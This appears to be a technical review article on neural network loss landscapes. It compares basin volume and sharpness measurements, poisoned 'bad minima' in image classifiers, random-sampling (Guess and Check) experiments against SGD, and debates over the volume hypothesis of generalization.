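Scherlis and Belrose also define the region by the network's predictions instead of its loss. A point belongs to the region if the predictions there differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This requires example inputs but no labels. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a local volume of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

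### Measurements on deliberately bad networks

Wu's team trained networks with 3,781 parameters using attack sets, and the bad minima had much larger leading eigenvalues than the good ones. The pattern held across dozens of networks on MNIST and SVHN, and for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The team cautioned that their measure could hardly distinguish minima with similar test accuracy.

The islands in a poisoned network's decision boundary may explain why its minimum is sharp. A small change to the weights shifts the boundary, and many training points lie close enough to it that their predicted labels change.

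Huang and colleagues varied the poison factor on SVHN and found that the basin's radius shrank as test accuracy fell. The basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger by volume than those of bad ones. If the SVHN network had 270,000 parameters, a difference of about 8% in radius would produce this gap.

Fan and colleagues tested much smaller amounts of poison. On MNIST, adding about 3 wrongly labelled images for every 100 correct ones was enough to make the basin noticeably smaller. Poison generally shrank the basin on CIFAR-10 too, but with small amounts, some random seeds gave basins at least as large as the normal ones. Fan's team attribute these exceptions to the network's low test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and to errors in the volume estimate.

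Scherlis and Belrose poisoned ConvNeXt Atto, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger local volume than the ordinary one. Local volume tends to fall as a network learns, and the poison at first only slowed learning. The poisoned network's volume became the smaller of the two after about 30,000 steps, around the time its losses on the validation images and the poison images began to diverge strongly.

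By the end, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume even when the researchers measured it only on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Comparing how the networks respond to weight changes can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't show in their answers on those images.

In all these comparisons, the bad networks trained on more images than the good ones, because they also had to fit the wrong labels. That alone might shrink a basin, even if all the labels were correct. The escape experiment by Damian's team partly avoids this problem, because their 48% network finished its training on the correct labels alone and still became flatter as it recovered.

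### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known objection to measuring sharpness. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's by $\alpha$ without changing any output, but this does change the curvatures. In the two-weight network with output $ab$ and target 1, the curvatures add up to 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, although both settings compute the same function and so generalize equally well.

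Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent copy that is as sharp as one likes. They also proved that the connected low-loss region around every such minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Total volume therefore can't distinguish a good minimum from a bad one. In the $ab$ network, for example, the region where $ab$ is within $s$ of 1 is a band along a hyperbola, and the part of it between $a=1$ and $a=A$ has area $2s\ln A$, which grows without limit as $A$ increases.

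Wu and colleagues reply that training starts from small random weights and so ends at solutions with small weights, not at extreme copies like these. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) provide some support in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They rescaled a trained network's layers with $\alpha = 5.9$ and continued training. Sharpness jumped, then quickly fell as the network returned to nearly the same function.

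Other researchers changed the measurement so that rescaling doesn't affect it. Filter normalization, which Huang's and Fan's teams used, makes each random change proportional to the size of the weights in the same filter or layer. If rescaling makes a layer ten times larger, the changes to it are also ten times larger, so the measured distances stay the same. *Relative flatness* instead combines the curvature with the size of the weights. In the $ab$ network, the curvature with respect to $a$ is $b^2$, and multiplying it by $a^2$ gives $(ab)^2 = 1$ for every rescaled copy. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) reports that this measure correlates better with generalization than several older ones.

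The volume that Huang's formula measures is less sensitive to rescaling than curvature is, even without normalization. Fan and colleagues calculated it exactly for the $ab$ network with $s = 0.2$ and got the same area, about 0.68, for every rescaled copy. They were unsure whether this extends to larger networks. It does if the two layers have the same number of weights, because rescaling then stretches one set of directions as much as it compresses the other. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Networks usually have layers of different sizes, so normalization is still necessary.

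### Errors in the volume estimates

Scherlis and Belrose found a different problem with the Monte Carlo formula. It is unbiased, so its average over infinitely many attempts would be the right volume. But with any realistic number of random directions, it will almost certainly underestimate the volume, by millions of orders of magnitude for large networks.

Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid in 270,000 dimensions, with half of its half-axes of length 1 and the other half of length 10. Its volume is that of a ball of radius $\sqrt{1\times 10} = 3.16$. A random direction has about equal parts along the short and long axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go. The distance to the edge follows from

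$$\frac{1}{r^2} \approx \frac12\left(\frac{1}{1^2}+\frac{1}{10^2}\right) = 0.505,$$

so $r \approx 1.41$. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of $(3.16/1.41)^{270{,}000}$, or about 95,000 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the volume lies in directions so rare that thousands of samples would miss them.

This possible error is much larger than the gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude that Huang's team measured between good and bad minima. Their comparison is reliable only if the formula underestimates the volume of both kinds of basin by similar amounts.

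Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find the flat directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. The larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one, because the formula almost never overestimates. The chance that it exceeds the true volume by 100 orders of magnitude, for example, is at most one in $10^{100}$. This method raised the estimates substantially, and the poisoned ConvNeXt still had the smaller volume. Scherlis and Belrose say it remains unclear how close even the improved estimates are to the truth.

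The formula depends almost entirely on the largest distance found, so an unusually large distance in one direction could make a small basin look large. Fan and colleagues also checked the distances directly. In their main comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest, average and smallest distances generally gave the same answer about which basin was bigger, and 50 random directions gave the same trends as 500.

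The formula also covers only the star-shaped part of a basin, the points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the low-loss region. Fan's team argue that a local measure may be more useful anyway, because the full low-loss region is often infinite and can contain networks with very different test accuracies.

That defence is reasonable when the aim is to describe one network. But we would have to add up the volumes of all the good solutions' basins to find out how much of the parameter space they fill, and many small basins can occupy more space than one large one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore distinguishes the volume of a single basin from the total volume of all zero-training-error networks with a given test accuracy.

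### Sharper minima from more correct data

Fan and colleagues also found a clear exception to the rule that flatter minima generalize better. They trained networks of the same design on correctly labeled MNIST training sets ranging from 60 images to all 60,000. Every network fit the smallest set, so each one is a minimum of the loss on those 60 images. The researchers then measured every basin using only that loss.

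The networks trained on 60 images had the largest basins but averaged only 67.5% test accuracy, while those trained on all 60,000 images had much smaller basins and reached 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 50 images reached 19.7%, and those trained on the full set reached 52.8%, again with smaller basins. The networks trained on few images are not bad global minima by the usual definition, because ordinary training on so little data produces them. The networks trained on the full sets are sharp but unusually good minima of the same loss.

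The number line with blue below 5 and red above it shows how a better solution can be less stable. If the only training points are blue at 1 and red at 7, the most stable boundary is at 4, because it can move 3 in either direction without causing an error. But it misclassifies every input between 4 and 5. More training points near 5 would move the boundary to the correct place, at 5. The correct boundary is less stable on the original two points, because it can move only 2 to the right before it misclassifies the red point.

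Fan's team found the same trend with convolutional networks, with SGD instead of AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), with a stricter loss cutoff and without filter normalization. Networks given more data also trained for more steps, but the extra steps probably don't explain the trend, because training much longer on the same MNIST images hardly changed the volume.

Whether larger basins go with better or worse generalization depends on how the networks came to differ:

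| Difference between the networks | Larger basins | Higher test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training data | Without wrong labels | Without wrong labels |
| Batch size | Small batches | Small batches |
| Optimizer | Sharpness-aware minimization | Sharpness-aware minimization |
| Amount of correct data | Less data | More data |
| Length of training on modular arithmetic | Shorter training | Longer training |

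Sharpness-aware minimization is a version of gradient descent that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. It reached larger basins than AdamW and modestly improved test accuracy.

Basins also shrink as the training set grows when the researchers measure each network on its own training set. On image datasets, the largest distance found was roughly proportional to $D^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the number of training images and $\alpha$ is a negative number. For the main MNIST network, $\alpha$ was about −0.18, so ten times as much data cut the distance by about a third. Because the network has roughly 235,000 parameters, this reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. Comparing volumes across training sets of different sizes is therefore misleading, although the value of $\alpha$ depends on the loss cutoff as well as the network.

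Part of the shrinkage in the poisoning experiments may therefore come from the extra images. But Fan's results suggest that wrong labels shrink a basin much more than the same number of correct ones. Fan interprets this to mean that most sharp minima generalize badly and a few generalize very well. With little data, training finds the large, mediocre basins. More data raises the loss in those basins, so training has to find smaller basins that it was unlikely to find before.

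The trend is weaker on some other problems. On the swiss roll and on modular arithmetic with larger training sets, networks trained on a given set sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on more data. The differences were about as large as those between random seeds, so they are hard to interpret.

### Volume during grokking

The last row of the table comes from a grokking experiment in which Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of an arithmetic table modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the volume of the basin shrank a great deal. The volume fell steadily, even during the long period when test accuracy stayed roughly constant. If flatness explained the late improvement, the basin should have grown.

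Fan's team suggest that the final network is simple in another sense. In earlier experiments on grokking, networks became easier to compress as they began to generalize. A network that follows a short rule can still need precisely set weights, just as a short formula can give very different results when one of its constants changes slightly.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) report the opposite trend in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. When they trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, its second-to-last layer stayed sharp, as measured by relative flatness, while the network memorized the training data, then became much flatter around the time the network began to generalize. When they added a penalty that pushed networks towards sharp solutions, generalization came later, even for ResNets on CIFAR-10, which do not normally show such a delay.

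The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Han's team measured one layer and accounted for the size of its weights, while Fan's team measured the volume over all the parameters of a different kind of network. One layer can become flatter while others become sharper. The penalty experiment is the stronger evidence that flatness matters because it changes flatness deliberately, but the penalty may also have slowed learning in other ways.

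*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites work on grokking which found that generalizing solutions occupy much more of the parameter space in total than memorizing ones. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes total volume as a complement to local flatness. Generalizing solutions can fill more space in total even if each of their basins is smaller. If each generalizing basin were a millionth the size of a memorizing one, but there were a billion times as many of them, they would fill a thousand times as much space.

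### Judging a single network

A sharpness value means little unless it is compared with that of a similar network. Zhang and Reid's team tracked one network on MNIST that reached zero training error at epoch 140. Over the following epochs, the network kept getting flatter even though its predictions stayed the same, because the cross-entropy loss continued to fall. The relationship between sharpness and test accuracy also depends on the optimizer. Among small networks made bad with attack sets, sharpness loosely tracked test accuracy under plain SGD. This relationship did not hold under Adam or under Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat regions, although neither optimizer changed test accuracy much.

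Accounting for rescaling doesn't make sharpness a reliable predictor of generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested sharpness measures that rescaling cannot change, on networks trained from scratch and on large pretrained models. Sharpness correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, but only poorly with generalization. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data from a different source than the training data.

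The ConvNeXt comparison worked because the two networks had the same design and the same clean training data. Testing a suspect network for poisoning this way would require a similar clean network, trained long enough for the difference in volume to appear. A smaller volume would then be a reason to test the suspect network further, but it wouldn't show which inputs the network gets wrong.

Zhang and Reid's team propose measuring the volume of a *function* instead of a basin. They define this volume as $P(f)$, the probability that random initial weights produce exactly the labelling $f$ of all the training and test images. Rescaling can't change $P(f)$, because it includes every parameter setting that gives those labels. Across the networks made bad with attack sets, $\log P(f)$ correlated closely with test accuracy, whichever optimizer the team used. The team tested only two-class tasks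 with at most 10,000 training images, and had to estimate $P(f)$ with a theory of infinitely wide networks.

This kind of volume also comes with a guarantee. For $m$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with zero training error has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

Suppose $P(f) = 10^{-30}$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With 500 training examples, the upper limit on the error rate is 14%. With 60 examples, the limit is 120%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Even a fairly large volume therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate when data are scarce. If $P(f)$ is $10^{-300}$, the limit is above 100% even with 500 examples. A large enough volume can guarantee that a network generalizes, but a small volume does not show that it fails to generalize.

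## Why does training from a random start avoid bad minima?

The network's architecture and the training algorithm both seem to help. Researchers have repeatedly drawn random weights for small networks until the networks fit the training set, and the resulting networks usually did far better than chance on new images. The architecture alone therefore makes the worst solutions unlikely. Networks trained by gradient descent usually did better still. Their lead in percentage points generally shrinks as the training set grows, but researchers disagree about whether it disappears.

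### Two explanations

One explanation is the optimizer's implicit bias. Gradient descent from small weights tends towards solutions with small norms or wide margins, which often generalize well. Training could therefore avoid bad minima even if there are many of them. However, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* cites theory and experiments in which this bias does not improve generalization.

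The other explanation, the volume hypothesis, credits the architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, define it precisely. Choose a distribution over weights, such as one that practitioners use for initialization, and let $\theta$ be a random draw from it. The volume of a set $G$ of solutions is then

$$V(G) = P\left(\theta \in G \;\middle|\; \theta \text{ fits the training data}\right).$$

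The hypothesis is that solutions that generalize well take up a much larger volume of parameter space than those that don't. Volume here means the total for all solutions of each kind, not the size of a single network's basin.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it explains SGD's success only if SGD reaches solutions with probability roughly proportional to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose note that the hypothesis's predictions are similar to those of the proposal that SGD acts like Bayesian sampling, which picks a network at random from those that fit the data.

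Huang and colleagues favoured the volume explanation partly because the choice of optimizer seemed to matter little. They trained VGG13 on CIFAR-10 with 11 gradient-based methods and two that use no gradients. The methods worked in quite different ways, and one of them, ProxProp, chooses its steps by solving least-squares problems. All 13 did far better on the test set than a linear model that also fitted the training data. But the methods could share a bias, for example if they all start from small random weights and change them gradually. A cleaner test would use a procedure that doesn't search.

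### Guess and Check

Guess and Check is such a procedure:

1. Draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Check whether the network classifies all the training images correctly.
3. If it does, keep it. If not, discard all the weights and start again.

The procedure draws each network independently from a chosen distribution and keeps those with zero training error. It never improves on an earlier network, so it follows no optimization path and has no optimizer bias. The networks it keeps are a fair sample of all zero-training-error networks under that distribution. Any accuracy above chance on new data therefore comes from the architecture and the distribution, and any further gain from training with SGD comes from the optimizer.

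The drawback of Guess and Check is the number of draws it needs. If a network's answers were uniformly random, it would fit 16 images from two classes about once in 65,536 draws and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 images would take about $10^{30}$ draws. Experiments with Guess and Check therefore use two classes and very few images.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran Guess and Check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the networks that Guess and Check found had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

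Chiang's team compared only networks with similar training losses, which they computed after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard length. In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledges that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most Guess and Check networks have higher losses. A low loss after rescaling means that the network fits the images by a wide margin. The result suggests that equally wide margins lead to similar accuracy, but SGD finds wide margins much more often than Guess and Check does, which is itself an optimizer bias.

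For larger training sets, the team used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and a greedy method samples randomly around the best solution so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD, but Chiang notes that these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Unlike Guess and Check, both methods build on earlier solutions.

### The effect of a better initialization

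*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and attributed the earlier result mainly to poor initial weights for SGD. One test compared 2,000 LeNets per method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test set, compared with 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the smaller initial weights standard for such networks, SGD reached 96.3%.

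Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network classifies an image correctly. Training then nearly stops while the decision boundary is still close to the images. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer doesn't change this network's predictions.

Guessing would be wrong on 50% of the images, a typical network with zero training error is wrong on about 17%, and a network trained by SGD from a good initialization is wrong on about 4%. Roughly speaking, the architecture removes two thirds of the errors in this easy task, and SGD removes most of the rest.

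Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang's team normalized the loss, which was by dividing the network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. A layer that passes $k$ numbers on unchanged doesn't amplify anything, but its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{k}$, which is 2 for $k=4$ and 10 for $k=100$. A wide network can therefore appear to have a smaller margin than a narrow one that computes the same function, so comparing networks of different widths at equal normalized loss is unfair.

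Chiang's team had concluded that wider networks have a larger volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein normalized the loss differently, using the steepest slope of the network's output that they found on the training and test images. When they held this normalized loss fixed, Guess and Check did worse as networks got wider. Because the choice of normalization can reverse the conclusion, they based their main results on the average test accuracy of all networks with zero training error.

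By that measure, wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference with Guess and Check. Deeper networks did worse with Guess and Check, and either worse or the same with SGD. The pattern held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, while the harm from depth comes from the architecture. They limit the claim about depth to very small training sets, since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

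### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Studies that estimate volumes with methods from physics are more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume its entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated this entropy for small fully connected networks that classify points on a spiral. Among networks with zero training error, those in the largest part of the parameter space had very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

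*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks with 40 to 2,500 training examples. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did at least as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. The published version (2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one task, the advantage faded once the network was 1,000 units wide.

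Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein, so they tested amounts in between. Each weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and about $10^{22866}$ settings. The researchers estimated $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

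They used the Wang–Landau method, a random walk through the possible networks that keeps a running estimate of $g$ for every combination:

1. Set every estimate to 1 and start from some network.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine) and measure the two accuracies of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability $\min\left(1,\ g_{\text{current}}/g_{\text{new}}\right)$, where each $g$ is the estimate for that network's combination of accuracies. Otherwise stay put.
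4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718, and count the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace $f$ by its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when $f$ is almost exactly 1.

At first the walk lands mostly on common combinations, so their estimates grow and further moves to them become less likely. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. Suppose 900 networks have one combination and 100 have another, each proposal is a random network, and the estimates have reached a ratio of 9 to 1. From the common group, 10% of proposals lead to the rare group, and the walk accepts them all. From the rare group, 90% of proposals lead to the common group, and the walk accepts one in nine of these, or 10% of all proposals. The walk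 therefore spends equal time in both groups.

Pakman and colleagues applied this to three convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. To save time, they counted only networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies, but the longest run still took 645 hours. From the counts, they found the most common test accuracy among networks with zero training error. The counts fall so steeply on either side of this accuracy that Guess and Check would almost certainly find a network with a test accuracy close to it.

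For comparison, they trained the same networks with gradients, using Adam and a method designed for binary weights. In the table, GD uses the whole training set at each step, and SGD uses small batches. Each cell gives test accuracy (%) for random sampling / GD / SGD.

| Data and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
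| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

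Averaged over the six rows, SGD's lead over random sampling fell from 23 points with 30 images to 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Between 300 and 600 images, the lead of GD or SGD grew again in 4 of the 12 comparisons. At 600 images, the leads of GD and SGD still ranged from 5 to 14 points.

### What a shrinking lead means

One method's lead over another can shrink in percentage points because both make fewer errors. For example, suppose a line from 0 to 10 is blue below 5 and red above it, and the training points nearest the border are blue at 3 and red at 8. Guess and Check with a single random boundary accepts any boundary between 3 and 8, and these misclassify 13% of the line on average. An optimizer that puts the boundary halfway, at 5.5, misclassifies 5%. With ten times as much data, the nearest points might be at 4.8 and 5.3, and the errors fall to 1.3% and 0.5%. The optimizer's lead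 drops from 8 percentage points to 0.8, but random sampling still makes 2.6 times as many errors.

On MNIST, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. Pakman and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the architecture's bias matters more, and the optimizer's less, as the training set grows. The Fashion-MNIST results support that interpretation better than the MNIST results, where the ratio rose.

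The amount of data may not fully explain the conflict between the earlier studies either. Yang and colleagues' results supported the volume explanation even on a task with 40 training examples, whereas Peleg and Hein found that SGD did clearly better with up to 32. The two teams also selected networks differently. Yang's team looked at networks with low training loss, while Guess and Check accepts any network that gets the training examples right, however small the margin. Chiang's results suggest that low-loss networks are better, so this difference could matter as much as the number of examples.

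Pakman's networks are also unusual because they have binary weights. Wider versions usually did a little better under random sampling, unlike the networks that Peleg and Hein tested.

### A case where gradient descent is necessary

Alexander and colleagues proved that the answer can depend on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorization, in which a model has to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements. The true table has low rank, meaning its rows follow a simple pattern. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of every other row, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second begins with 3, its other number must be 6.

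The model represents the table as a product of $d$ weight matrices, and its width $k$ is the size of the inner ones. When $k$ is very large, random weights produce a table whose entries are almost independent Gaussian numbers. The first three entries then give almost no information about the fourth, so Guess and Check does barely better than a draw that ignores the training data. Its advantage shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small weights recovers the table in a two-matrix version of this problem. According to the team, the two results together are the first proof that gradient descent can generalize where Guess and Check fails.

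Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one. Deep networks that fit the measurements therefore also tend to predict the rest of the table correctly. At depth $d$, the probability that Guess and Check fails is at most proportional to $1/d$. Experiments with 5 by 5 tables and 15 measurements showed both trends.

The proofs don't cover ordinary image classifiers. The theorem on width excludes ReLU units and fixes in advance how closely the model must fit the data, so Guess and Check might do better under a stricter requirement. The theorem on depth assumes a linear model and a true table of rank one, which is the kind of table that deep random products tend to produce. Peleg and Hein found that depth made Guess and Check worse on images, where nothing guarantees that the true function resembles what deep random networks tend to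 produce.

### Gradients that reinforce one another

These experiments don't show why gradient descent sometimes does better than random sampling. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that similar examples have similar gradients, which add up, so training changes the network most in the directions that help many examples at once.

The idea is easy to follow in a linear model like one in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022). Suppose there are five training examples, all with label 1. Each has one feature of its own and one that all five share. Under squared loss, the gradients on the five examples point along

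$$(1,0,0,0,0,1),\quad (0,1,0,0,0,1),\quad \dots,\quad (0,0,0,0,1,1).$$

The five examples together change the shared feature's weight five times as much as any other. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends with a weight of 5/6 on the shared feature and 1/6 on each of the others. A new example that has the shared feature and one never seen before gets a prediction of 5/6, close to the correct value. Without the shared feature, the model could fit all five examples by giving each individual feature a weight of 1, but its prediction for the new example would be 0. The same algorithm generalizes when the data have something in common and memorizes when they don't, which matches how networks behave on correct and random labels.

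The example also shows the link to algorithmic stability. If we leave out one of the five training points and train on the other four, the model's prediction for the missing point drops only from 1 to 4/5, so that point had little influence. Without the shared feature, the prediction drops from 1 to 0.

We can test the mechanism by weakening directions that only a few examples support, for example by replacing the average gradient for each weight with the median. In the first version, each individual feature has gradient values of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a median of 0, so the model learns only the shared feature. In the second version, every median is 0, so the model learns nothing. Chatterjee reports that modifying gradient descent based on this idea can greatly reduce overfitting.

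To see how this account relates to volume, suppose we draw all the weights in the same model from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and keep those that fit the five examples almost exactly. The shared feature's weight is again 5/6 on average, so random sampling also favours what the examples have in common. But the weight of the unseen feature can take any value, and the model gives a new example the right sign only 78% of the time, or 83% with 50 training examples. Gradient descent from zero always gets the sign right.

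If gradient descent starts instead from random weights with standard deviation 1, it does not change the unseen feature's weight, and its solutions have exactly the same distribution as those from random sampling. Gradient descent's advantage in this model therefore comes entirely from starting with small weights. This resembles Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD from large initial weights was no better than Guess and Check, though the vanishing gradient was another cause in their networks.

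Chatterjee and Zielinski later measured how well gradients align during the training of real networks and found more evidence that alignment is linked to generalization. But *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes their conclusion that "this connection is complicated". One complication is that a few difficult examples dominate the gradient once the network gets the ordinary ones right.

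### Starting next to a bad solution

A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper wrote that an early version had significantly influenced the theory of coherent gradients, and asked whether the theory could explain the results. Possibly, gradients from different images align only if the network's features already respond to what the images share, and learning random labels for the masked copies discourages such features.

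In the linear model, suppose earlier training has weakened the shared feature to a tenth of its original strength. The five gradients now add up to 0.5 for the shared weight and 1 for each of the others. Gradient descent from zero still fits all five examples, but the shared feature contributes only about 0.05 to the prediction for a new example. The model now memorizes the training examples, even though they have as much in common as before. Measuring how well gradients align at the random-label start would test this explanation.

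The random-label result doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, which concerns weights drawn at random. If bad solutions fill a tiny part of the parameter space, a random start is unlikely to land near one. But their small volume doesn't keep SGD from reaching one when training starts nearby, and plain SGD from the random-label start fits the correct labels after moving only a short distance. Explaining such a run requires knowing which starting points lead to which solutions, a problem Huang's team raised when they asked how to identify the regions from which training reaches good minima.

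The result does rule out stronger versions of both explanations, in which a good architecture or the implicit bias of SGD guarantees a good outcome from every starting point.

Peleg and Hein took networks that Guess and Check had found, with zero training error and mediocre test accuracy, and continued training them with SGD. Almost all improved and ended up about as good as networks that SGD had trained from a random start. A perfect fit alone therefore doesn't stop SGD from improving a network. These networks had weights of ordinary size and probably fitted the images by small margins, so the cross-entropy gradient was still large. Training on random labels produces larger weights and different features. The random-label networks were also trained on 50,000 images rather than 16, so comparing the two cases suggests a cause but doesn't establish one.

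Grokking is another case in which volume doesn't predict where a network is at a given time. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that generalizing solutions have an especially large volume in grokking tasks, yet gradient-based optimizers first get stuck for a long time in solutions that don't generalize. The paper compares this to cooling molten glass so fast that its atoms can't reach their most stable arrangement. Its own optimizer, based on Wang–Landau sampling, eliminated the delay without constraining the size of the weights.

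### Volume or simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also criticize the volume hypothesis, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". How well a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as on the weights and the training set. If we relabelled the SVHN test images to match the poisoned network's answers, that network would have perfect test accuracy and the ordinary one would do badly, even though the weights and volumes would be unchanged. We therefore can't say that "good" solutions fill most of the space without already knowing which answers are right on new data.

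One explanation is that training from a random start usually begins with a simple function. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and we can check this without test data. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest description. If each extra bit halves the probability, a function that takes 30 bits to describe comes up about once in a billion draws, while one that takes 1,000 bits comes up about once in $10^{301}$.

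If the true rule is simple, the network then generalizes, much as a large function volume $P(f)$ guarantees a low error rate. If random weights produce the true rule once in a billion draws, Guess and Check needs at most about a billion tries. With 500 training examples, its chance of accepting a function that is wrong on at least 5% of inputs is then below 1%, however many parameters the network has. On this account, when the true rule is simple, good solutions have a large volume because of that simplicity.

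*Deep lifts* (2026) gives a related reason why random solutions can generalize even in large networks. A large volume of the weights that fit the data behaves like the weights of a smaller network. The paper covers deep networks with continuous weights and noisy labels, which earlier theory on random solutions did not.

The simplicity account still assumes that the true rule is simple for this architecture. Huang's team built a task that violates this assumption. Red and blue points lie in rings, and a circle between the two inner rings separates the classes. Their network consistently found the circle when the gap between these rings was wide, but when they narrowed the gap, SGD found irregular boundaries that picked out red points and avoided the more numerous blue ones. A circle is just as easy to describe in both versions, but fitting it through a narrow gap requires much more precise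 weights. The volume hypothesis predicts this failure, though an optimizer biased towards wide margins would fail in the same way.

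## How much does a perfect training fit leave undecided about behaviour on other data?

A perfect training fit alone tells us almost nothing about how a network will behave on other data. Ordinary training narrows the possibilities much more, since repeated runs reach nearly the same accuracy on new examples from the same source. But runs that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently on other kinds of examples, such as pixelated photographs or scans from an unfamiliar camera.

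It is easy to confuse three claims here:

1. Many behaviours are compatible with the same perfect fit. The poisoned networks prove this, as does the count of possible labelings.
2. Gradient descent on the correct labels can reach more than one of these behaviours. The random-label start proves this, but only for a start that somebody prepared.
3. Ordinary training does reach more than one of them. Bad global minima can't establish this, since ordinary training avoids them.

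To test whether ordinary training reaches different behaviours, researchers compare networks that all do well on the test set.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with about equal accuracy on held-out data from the training source. A bad global minimum would not be among these networks, because it does poorly on held-out data. The team asked whether the networks also behave alike on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a network arrives at its answers.

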